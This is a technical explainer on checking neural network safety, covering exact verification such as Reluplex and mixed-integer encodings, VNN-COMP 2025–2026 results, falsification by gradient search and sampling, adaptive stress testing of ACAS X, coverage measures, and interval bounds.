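# Checking neural network safety by simulation and approximation when exact verification is too costly

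## The safety question and the cost of an exact answer

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that tries to prove or refute statements about what a trained neural network does on every input in a given set. Ordinary testing is weaker because engineers run the network on a finite list of inputs and inspect the results. Even a network with only five input numbers accepts infinitely many inputs, and correct results on a million of them don't prove that the network is correct on the rest. A proof would cover every input in the set, but it can take far more computing time than anyone has, so much practical work relies on faster substitutes such as simulation and approximation.

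Most verification research concerns feedforward networks with ReLU activations. These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(0, a). If hidden layer i has weight matrix Wᵢ and bias vector bᵢ, its values are vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). Training sets the weights and biases. The trained network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors, often a very complicated one.

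A verification question about a network specifies an input region D and a safety property. The region might be all images that differ from one photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. The property is that no input in D produces a forbidden output, such as the wrong label. The reachable set is the set of all outputs that inputs in D can produce, so the property holds exactly when this set contains no forbidden output. An input in D that produces a forbidden output is a counterexample. For a system that acts over time, the question has the same form, but a whole run in some environment replaces the single input.

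A verifier can return "safe", "violated" or "unknown", where "unknown" includes running out of time. Many tools print "unsat" for safe and "sat" for violated, because they search for an input that satisfies a description of the violation. A "violated" verdict normally comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once. No single run can confirm a "safe" verdict, because it covers infinitely many inputs.

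### Sound and complete

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as safe is true, and complete if it returns "safe" for every property that is true. A program can easily meet either condition alone, since always answering "unknown" makes it sound and always answering "safe" makes it complete.

Some programs search the input region for a counterexample and return "safe" whenever they find none. Szász and colleagues point out that such a program is complete. If no counterexample exists, the search cannot find one, so every true property gets the verdict "safe". Completeness in this sense does not require a thorough search. The program is not sound, because the search may miss a counterexample that does exist.

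Researchers also use "sound" and "complete" differently. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a method sound if both its positive and negative answers are right, and complete if it can always reach an answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce a description of the verifier PyRAT that calls it complete for ReLU networks because, given enough time, it always ends in true or false. Readers may need to check which sense a tool's documentation uses. Here, exact verification means using a method that, given enough time, is both sound and complete in the sense of Szász and colleagues for the mathematical network. These properties may not hold for a network running on a real chip, which rounds its numbers.

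### On or off: how exact methods work

When a ReLU neuron's weighted sum a is zero or more, the neuron is on and outputs a; when a is negative, it is off and outputs 0. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function on the corresponding part of the input region. If linear inequalities describe the region and the forbidden outputs, checking whether that function can reach a forbidden output is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n neurons have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up to *Reluplex*, gives 2ⁿ linear sub-problems as the worst case for a solver that splits on every neuron.

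Katz and colleagues work through a small network with one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Suppose the output is their sum, the input region is 0 to 1, and any output from 0.5 to 1 is forbidden. Each neuron can be on or off, which gives four patterns. Both off is impossible, both on requires x = 0, and the second on with the first off requires a negative x, which is outside the region. Only one pattern is left to examine, and it contains the counterexample x = 0.5. Most patterns in large networks are also empty, so an efficient verifier has to rule them out in bulk.

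One way to hand the search to existing software is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write out the encoding. For a neuron with weighted sum a and output y, it adds a helper variable s and a switch z that must be 0 or 1, and requires:

- a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- y ≤ M⁺(1 − z) and s ≤ M⁻z

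M⁺ and M⁻ are constants large enough that a always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. If z = 0, then s must be 0 and y equals a, so the neuron is on. If z = 1, then y must be 0 and the neuron is off. The solver searches for switch settings that let the network reach a forbidden output, and if it proves that none exist, the property is true. The constants are guaranteed to exist only when the input region limits every input, which it nearly always does in practice.

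The other approach is satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver combines a search over true/false choices, here the on/off states, with a check of the arithmetic those choices imply. When a few states already contradict each other, the solver discards every pattern that contains them.

*Reluplex* is an SMT solver that postpones choosing whether each neuron is on or off. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by letting a neuron's input and output disagree and repairing the disagreement later. In the small example, it starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, as the forbidden range requires. It then sets the first neuron's output to 0.5 to match, then the same neuron's input, then x itself. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so the solver has found a counterexample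 without choosing a state for any neuron. It splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case in this field is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers explored replacing it with 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.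 The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLUs.

Three hundred ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Katz and colleagues found that once their solver had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds it had derived often fixed the state of all the others. For a property about a distant and much slower intruder, the solver proved 41 of the 45 networks safe with about 1.5 million splits in total, an average of about 37,000 per network. The deepest chain of nested splits in their results is 69, far short of 300.

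It was still slow. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing, and the other four networks hit the time limit. A property of a single network, that it never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, also timed out. Another single-network property turned out to be violated after about 11 hours of search, and the counterexample confirmed a fault that simulations had already shown. Simulation had thus found the fault without any exact method. What it could not do was establish the properties that hold: earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to exclude faulty behaviour in a continuous network. (Their proofs concern the advisories and not the flight that follows, so they do not by themselves exclude a collision.)

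General-purpose solvers did much worse than *Reluplex* on eight simple queries with a four-hour limit. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. The optimiser Gurobi solved three, all within about a second, but timed out on every query that required case splits. *Reluplex* solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The number of neurons was the same for every solver, so the differences came from how each one handled the splitting.

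### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which is a theoretical reason to expect slow cases. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

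The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true/false statements to hold, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. The network computes this expression for each clause and adds the results, so its output can reach the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution. Extra neurons push the inputs towards 0 or 1. An exact verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

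Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of this argument. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the short certificate, without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. They used the on/off pattern instead, which leaves only a linear program to solve. They also fixed the part of the construction that ties real-valued inputs to true and false. The theorem still holds, and they strengthened it by showing that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, no matter how large the rest of the network is.

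Unless P = NP, no exact method runs in polynomial time on all ReLU networks. This result concerns how running time grows across an infinite family of problems, so it doesn't establish whether a particular network is hard to verify. A property of an ACAS Xu network, for example, may be quick to check or take impractically long. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas need not be hard. The 2026 verification competition included 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved every one.

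The theorem also points to an asymmetry that matters for methods that need less computation. The NP question is whether a counterexample exists. A counterexample is easy to check, so a lucky guess at an input can prove a network unsafe. Guessing inputs cannot prove a network safe, because that requires ruling out every counterexample, and no known kind of short certificate does this for every safe network.

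### Where exact tools stand in 2026

The best public measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, each consisting of one network, one property and one time limit. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which are mostly a few minutes or less per instance. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing.

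The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 instances, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers wrote it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT came third with 2,679, or 79%. Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck rely on branch and bound, which splits a problem into parts and computes output bounds for each part until every part is settled. α,β-CROWN also won the 2025 edition, which used the same scoring rules and had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track.

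For the ACAS Xu networks the change since 2017 is dramatic. The 2026 benchmark had 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and all three leading tools solved every one, including the strong-turn property on which *Reluplex* had timed out. Other benchmarks are much less settled:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Time limit for each | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
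| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% |

A smaller network can be harder to verify than a larger one. α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, solved all 18 instances for the largest network. Some of these change only a single pixel, and such a small change presumably leaves most neurons in a known state. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but they contain operations that do not divide into "on" and "off" states, and they account for 77 of the 209 instances α,β-CROWN left unsolved.

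The overall figure of 94% can mislead in other ways too. Almost a third of all instances are the easy sentence classifiers, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. In those instances, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes this list as input. Several image benchmarks instead lower the overall figure, because their proposers removed the instances that a basic method could already prove.

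The organisers usually do not know the true answer, so they count an instance as "solved" when a tool returns "safe", unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT returned "safe" for all 200 instances and received full marks, while no other tool solved more than 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed the instances where a standard attack could find a counterexample, so a wrong "safe" verdict was unlikely to be contradicted. ACT may have been right every time, but its score is weak evidence of that.

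The background material for one of the benchmarks includes a less selective test. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, and 2,994 of them (5%) timed out. These networks had been trained to make proofs easier, so the share would probably be higher for networks trained without that aim. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% and the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. For another pair, with a larger input region, widening made no difference to the timeouts. How long verification takes depends on the network, the region and the training together, and is hard to predict without trying.

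### The cheaper checks

Inexact methods can do a good part of what the exact tools do. One deliberately basic entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes bounds on the outputs, first with a basic method and then with a tighter version of it. It never splits the problem into parts, yet it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances, or 46%. When a problem is too large for an exact tool, there are often three options left, each with different limitations. One can search and compute bounds as SuperSimple does, check a simpler model in place of the network, or estimate how often failures occur.

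| Kind of check | What a good result means | What a bad result means | Error it can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample | The search found no violation among the inputs or runs it tried | The property is false, and the counterexample shows it | Missed violation |
| Bounds on the outputs | The property is true for the whole input region | Unknown: the bounds include a forbidden output, which the network may never produce | False alarm |
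| Surrogate (a simpler model in the network's place) | The property is true of the surrogate, and of the network only if a proven limit on the difference between them allows it | The surrogate violates the property, and the network may or may not | Missed violation or false alarm |
| Failure-rate estimate | Violations are probably rarer than a stated rate, for inputs from a stated distribution | Violations are probably more frequent than the acceptable rate | Missed violation if it is rare; a wrong rate if the sample is unlucky or the distribution is unrealistic |

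## Searching for a violation

Searching for a counterexample is usually the first step because it takes little computation, and finding one proves that the network violates the safety property. Failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds, but even tools that can produce proofs often search first. For example, NNV, which came fifth in the 2026 verification competition, tries a fixed number of sample inputs before it attempts a proof.

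Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this kind of search falsification. Most of the methods they cover treat the system as a black box, choosing inputs and observing results without looking inside. Falsification can therefore be used on systems too large or messy for a proof, but it is hard to decide how many attempts without finding a violation are enough.

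### Turning the property into a number

If violations are rare, random guessing can run for a very long time without finding one, and a yes-or-no result doesn't show where to look next. Testers therefore write the property as a number that is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails, then try to minimize it. For an image classifier, a natural choice is the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. For two vehicles, it can be the miss distance, which is the gap between them at their closest approach.

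Requirements about whole runs need something more general. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Corso and colleagues use it to write the absence of a near mid-air collision: at all times, two aircraft must not be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. The robustness of a run is a number that measures how far the run is from breaking such a formula. The standard rules for computing it are simple:

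- A basic condition such as "horizontal distance is at least 500 feet" has its margin as robustness, here the distance minus 500.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Two aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision if, at every moment, they are far enough apart either horizontally or vertically. The robustness of a run is therefore the minimum over time of max(horizontal distance − 500, vertical distance − 100), with distances in feet. Suppose the aircraft pass 700 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet apart vertically. The margins are 200 and −20 feet, and the larger one counts, so the run is safe by 200 feet.

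Robustness can fail to reflect progress in the search. In the same example, if the search finds a run in which the vertical gap is 10 feet instead of 80, the robustness is still 200. Variables with large values tend to dominate in this way. The minimum and maximum also make robustness change abruptly, because a small change can shift the worst moment from one part of the run to another. Corso and colleagues list several remedies, including smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum, rescaling the variables, and an algorithm that learns which variable to focus on in each round. Rescaling requires each variable's range, which the tester may not know in advance.

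### Following the gradient

For a network on its own, the most common search is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the margin gives, for each input number, the direction in which a small change lowers the margin fastest, and software can compute it at a cost similar to a few runs of the network. PGD repeats one step:

x ← the point of D closest to x − η · sign(∇m(x))

The method moves every input number by a small step η in the direction that lowers the margin m. If the result is outside the input region D, the method moves it back into the region. The search stops when the margin becomes negative or the steps run out.

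The two-neuron network from the previous section, whose output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how PGD can miss a violation. Outputs from 0.5 to 1 are forbidden, so the margin is 0.5 minus the output. Suppose the input region now runs from −0.3 to 1 and the step size η is 0.2. From x = 0.2, PGD moves to 0.4 and then to 0.6, where the margin is −0.1, so 0.6 is a counterexample. From x = −0.1, the gradient points the other way, and PGD moves to −0.3. This is the edge of the region, so PGD stays there with a margin of 0.2 however many more steps it takes. Restarting it from a positive x can find the violation.

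Practical attacks therefore restart many times from random points. The vision transformer benchmark in the verification competition excludes instances with easy counterexamples, which were found by an attack using 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image. Even with up to 100,000 gradient steps per image, such an attack can miss a violation.

### Spreading samples over the region

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, takes the black-box approach to the same problem. It generates inputs from a Sobol sequence, whose points cover a region more evenly than random points do. A local optimiser then makes small changes to the inputs with the most extreme outputs, to push those outputs further up or down.

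The 2026 competition allows a rough comparison between the two approaches. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entrant, finds all its counterexamples with PGD. The table shows how many violated properties each tool found, according to Ladner and colleagues. It includes the winner, α,β-CROWN, for reference.

| Benchmark | Inputs per network | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple (PGD) | SobolBox (sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
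| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 662 | 662 | 203 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 33 | 33 | did not enter |

Sampling does slightly better than gradients with five inputs, but finds less than a third of the violations with 30. A likely reason is that violations fill a rapidly shrinking fraction of the input region as inputs are added. If they fill a tenth of the range of each input, they fill one part in 100,000 of a five-dimensional region and one part in 10³⁰ of a thirty-dimensional one. No practical number of evenly spread points will land on a violation in the larger region, so finding one depends almost entirely on the local refinement.

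In the 3-SAT row, by contrast, knowing where violations can occur helped more than a better general-purpose search. Violations in those networks occur only where every input is 0 or 1, and SobolBox now has a mode that rounds its samples to those values. In 2025, before its description mentioned this mode, it found 10 of the 50 violations.

With very little effort, SuperSimple found 1,007 violations over the whole main track, 85% of the winner's 1,182. But 662 of each total came from the sentence classifiers, and without that benchmark SuperSimple found 345 to the winner's 520, or 66%. On a benchmark with counterexamples planted to defeat PGD, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

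### When an empty search counts as "safe"

Most search tools return "unknown" when they find no violation, but SobolBox sometimes returns "safe", meaning that the property holds. It does this when no forbidden output fits within the lowest and highest values it has for each output after the refinement. These limits are only the most extreme values the search reached. The true range may be wider, so a forbidden output can lie just outside them. Das describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

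The 2025 competition tested that confidence. Under the strict scoring rule, SobolBox had 1,122 accepted "safe" verdicts, the third-highest count of the seven tools and more than the exact verifier PyRAT. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. They then rescored every tool, this time accepting counterexamples that met the description of the violation to within 0.000001. SobolBox's incorrect results rose to 437, and its accepted "safe" verdicts fell to 740.

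Both changes amount to 382 verdicts, all from the sentence classifiers. SobolBox had 795 accepted "safe" verdicts on these networks under the strict rule and 413 with the tolerance, so 48% were overturned. The networks are tiny, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Among the 1,080 instances, competing tools found 647 violated properties and SobolBox found 215.

A tolerance of one millionth matters this much because a "safe" verdict counts as correct unless some tool supplies a valid counterexample. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network again. Because different hardware rounds numbers differently, a counterexample that violated the property on the tool's machine can fall just short of a violation on the organisers' machine. Under the strict rule, that counterexample was invalid, so the "safe" verdict stood. The tolerance changed none of SobolBox's answers, but it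 allowed the organisers to accept counterexamples like this one against them.

The strict results contradict themselves. α,β-CROWN received credit on all 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, for 433 "safe" verdicts and 647 violations. SobolBox received credit for 795 "safe" verdicts on the same instances, so the scoring accepted both "safe" and a violation as correct for at least 362 of them.

Allowing a tolerance can give the wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can be true as written but false once its constraints are relaxed. For 2026 they divided counterexamples into classes. The input must now lie exactly within the stated region. If the output in a fixed reference run also lies exactly within the forbidden region, the counterexample is fully valid and overturns "safe" verdicts from other tools. If the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001,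 the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but other tools are not penalised. Two tools can therefore still earn points for contradictory verdicts, but only in these borderline cases.

Most of the violations reported in 2025 were probably real. In 2026, when inputs were checked exactly, the two leading tools each reported 662 violated sentence-classifier properties, slightly more than the year before. The number should have dropped if the earlier violations had occurred only because the tolerance allowed inputs outside the region. This evidence is not conclusive because of the looser tolerance on outputs.

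By 2026, SobolBox had gained a wider global search and an extra search around each extreme point, and that year it had no accepted "safe" verdicts on the sentence classifiers. Over the whole track it had 204 accepted "safe" verdicts, 355 violations and 2 incorrect results. All but one of the "safe" verdicts were for networks with at most five inputs, and other tools' proofs confirm nearly all of these. So a search that finds no violation can be a decent guide to safety when the region has few dimensions. SobolBox lost points for being more cautious and finished twelfth of thirteen.

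### Searching for a bad run

When a system acts over time, the search covers sequences of disturbances, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles. With ten options at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Corso and colleagues group the methods for finding violations according to how much information they need about the simulator.

Black-box optimisation treats the entire sequence as one long input and needs only the final robustness. Simulated annealing, a typical example, makes a random change to the sequence and runs the simulation again. It keeps any change that lowers the robustness, and keeps a change that raises it with probability exp(−β × increase), so a larger β makes the search less likely to accept an increase. Accepting some increases lets the search leave a dead end, such as the edge at −0.3 in the two-neuron example. This approach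 works less well on long runs because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Path planning uses the state of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of all vehicles. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a random target state, finds the closest state it has already reached, and tries disturbances that move the simulation from there towards the target. Over many rounds it grows a tree of reachable states, and it can reuse the beginning of one run for many others. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state and a sensible measure of how close two states are. Closeness is much harder to define for a mixture of speeds, angles and software settings than for positions on a map.

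Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a function that maps the current state to the next disturbance. Training rewards disturbances that lead towards failure. A policy doesn't have to store a complete sequence, so it works better on long runs, and it can also handle a simulator with randomness outside the tester's control. However, training may need a great many simulations and can be brittle. If the policy finds no failure, the tester can't tell from this alone whether the system is safe or the policy was badly trained.

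### Adaptive stress testing

An unrestricted search for failures often finds useless ones. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the test vehicle too late for any control system to prevent the crash. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely failure. This requires a disturbance model, a probability distribution over what the environment may do, which engineers write from expert knowledge or fit to data.

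The method casts the search as a Markov decision process, the standard framework for choosing actions step by step. The state s is the state of the whole simulation, covering both the system under test and its surroundings. The action is the disturbance x at the current time step, and the simulator then works out the next state. The aim is to find the sequence with the highest probability

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)

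among all sequences that end in failure. A learning algorithm plays the part of a hostile environment and receives a reward at each step:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance during the run
- a fixed bonus R if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total. For example, one three-step failure needs two ordinary disturbances with probability 0.5 each and a rare one with probability 0.001, for a product of 0.00025. Another needs three mildly unusual disturbances with probability 0.1 each, for a product of 0.001. Their logarithms add up to about −8.3 and −6.9, so the second failure, which is four times as likely, gives the learner a higher total.

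The bonus R has to be large enough that a collision scores higher than a miss. Suppose R is 0, an ordinary run misses by d = 5, and causing a collision requires disturbances whose log-probabilities add up to 8 less than in the ordinary run. The collision then scores 3 points lower than the miss, so the learner will favor the miss. Raising R to 100 fixes this. The miss distance guides the learner only until it can produce failures. After that, the reward favors more probable failures but does not distinguish a mild failure from a severe one.

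Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They were on the team validating the system while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. The forbidden event was a near mid-air collision, with the same limits as in the formula above, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the procedure would be the same for one because the method doesn't use the internal workings of the system being tested.

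The simulation combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, and the prototype was a compiled program that hid its internal state. The learner could not see the state or set the disturbances directly, so it chose random seeds instead. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always gives the same "random" results. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) attributes this choice to the simulator's complexity. To return to an earlier moment, the learner restarted the simulation and replayed the seeds that led there.

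The search algorithm is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of the tree is a sequence of seeds. One round has four parts:

1. Starting from the beginning of the run, the algorithm follows existing branches. It favours seeds with high rewards so far, and adds a bonus for seeds it has rarely tried.
2. At each point it may add a new random seed, but only while the number of seeds there is below kNᵃ, where N is the number of visits and k and a are settings. With k = 1 and a = 0.5, a point with 100 visits has at most 10 seeds. Without this limit the algorithm would try new seeds forever and learn little about any of them.
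3. When it leaves the known part of the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds.
4. It uses the total reward to update its estimates along the branch, and saves the sequence if it is the best so far.

Random seeds produce disturbances in proportion to their probability, so the search leans towards likely events. But seed 18 need not produce a disturbance similar to seed 17's, so the algorithm can't adjust a seed to make a promising gust slightly stronger. It can only choose among the gusts it has drawn, and may never find a failure that depends on one very specific disturbance.

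Lee and colleagues searched for failures in encounters between two aircraft and between three, and reported those they found to the ACAS X developers. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace, by running two simulators side by side and rewarding sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A failure shared by both systems may be unavoidable, but a failure of ACAS X alone points to something the developers could fix. Ordinary random simulation is particularly bad at finding such cases because ACAS X failures are already rare, and TCAS avoids only some of them.

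A failure found this way is a counterexample for the simulated system, though a real aircraft might behave differently. It is less certain to be the most likely failure, because this kind of tree search approaches the best answer as the number of rounds grows without limit, and Lee and colleagues stopped after a fixed number. Their result is the most likely failure among those the search encountered. If the search finds no failure, the system may still have one, possibly quite a likely one.

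### Deciding when to stop

Some testers use coverage measures to decide when to stop a search that has found no violation. A coverage measure rates, from 0 to 1, how well the tests fill the space of possible inputs or disturbances, and testing ends when the score is close to 1. One family of measures is statistical and uses estimates of failure probability. Corso and colleagues also describe two geometric measures.

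Dispersion measures the gaps that the tests leave in the space. In the version that is practical to compute, the tester lays a grid with spacing δ over the space and measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, counting any distance above δ as δ. Coverage is 1 minus the ratio of the average distance to δ. Suppose one disturbance ranges from 0 to 1, the grid points are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the tests are at 0 and 0.5. The capped distances are 0, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.15, so coverage is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4.

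Star discrepancy measures how unevenly the tests are spread over the space. It is the largest difference, over all parts of the space, between a part's share of the tests and its share of the volume. If half the tests fall in a tenth of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.4, and coverage is at most 0.6.

A good score on either measure is weak evidence that a network has no violations. A dispersion score of 1 requires a test at every grid point, but the tests can still miss a violation that lies between points. A finer grid narrows the gaps but quickly requires too many tests. Even five grid points per input make 3,125 points for five inputs and about 9 × 10²⁰ for thirty. Low discrepancy doesn't ensure that violations are found either. SobolBox uses Sobol sequences, which are designed to have low discrepancy, and it still missed two thirds of the violated sentence-classifier properties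 in 2025.

For long runs, testers can measure coverage of the states the system reaches instead of coverage of the disturbances. But many states may be unreachable, such as a car being parked while moving at full speed, and then the score never gets near 1. Testers can work around this by stopping when more tests hardly raise the score. However, the score also levels off when a search keeps revisiting the same few situations, so this rule can end a search too early.

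Coverage measures are still useful for finding neglected parts of the space. But they are weak evidence that a system is safe, because they describe which points were tested, not how the network behaves between them.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Two episodes from machine learning research show that a system can be unsafe even when a seemingly strong search finds no violation. The first concerns defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong label. In 2018 many proposed defences appeared to resist gradient attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that came without a proof and had been accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Counterexamples still existed, and new attacks broke six of the seven defences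 completely and one partially.

Some of the defences processed the image in a way that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. The output of rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack therefore ran the network normally but computed the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The resulting direction is only approximately right, but it was good enough for the attack. Other defences added randomness, which changed the gradient on every run, so the attack averaged the gradient over many runs.

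Athalye and colleagues also gave some warning signs of a faulty attack that testers can still use. An attack allowed to change the image without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. If it fails even then, it is broken, and its failure on a small region is no evidence that the region is safe. A gradient attack is also suspect if it finds no counterexamples where random sampling does.

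Some networks have the same problem without anyone intending it. The verification competition includes traffic sign classifiers that use the sign function, which outputs only −1 or 1 and is flat almost everywhere. In the 2026 benchmark, α,β-CROWN found violations of 36 of the 45 properties, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT 1. The other tools found none. Zero gradients are a plausible reason for the low counts, although some tools may not support these networks.

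### Go programs that lost to weak opponents

The second example concerns whole runs, in this case games of Go. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, had learned by playing millions of games against itself, which amounts to an enormous test against a very strong opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

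The opponent played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to use the trick without computer help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs. Millions of games of self-play had not exposed the weakness because an opponent that plays well has little reason to enter such positions.

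This weakness proved difficult to repair. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested that repair and two others: training repeatedly against newly trained attackers, and replacing the network with a different type, a vision transformer. Some of the repaired programs resisted the attacks already known, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically against it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

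## Bounding the outputs with intervals and linear functions

A search tests inputs one at a time, so some inputs always remain untested. Bounding methods handle the whole input region at once. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the region can produce and usually some that it can't. If this set contains no forbidden output, the property holds. If it does, the verdict is "unknown", because the violation may be a false alarm, an output that the network never produces from that region.

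Bounding methods never miss a violation in the mathematical network (rounding on a real chip is a separate problem), but they can fail to prove a true property. How often this happens depends on how much the method overestimates the reachable set, and a tighter estimate usually takes more computation.

A small network shows the differences. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. Its two hidden neurons have the weighted sums a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and its output is y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). The property to check is that y stays below 2.6. This holds because y equals 2x₁ when both neurons are on, x₁ + |x₂| when one is on, and 0 when both are off, so it never exceeds 2.

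### Intervals

Interval propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Since x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], both a and b lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns each interval into [0, 2], and adding them puts y in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is above 2.6, so the verdict is "unknown".

Storing each interval as a centre and a radius, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), is convenient for a full layer. If the layer has weight matrix W, the new centres are W times the old centres plus the biases, and the new radii are |W| times the old radii, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network a few times.

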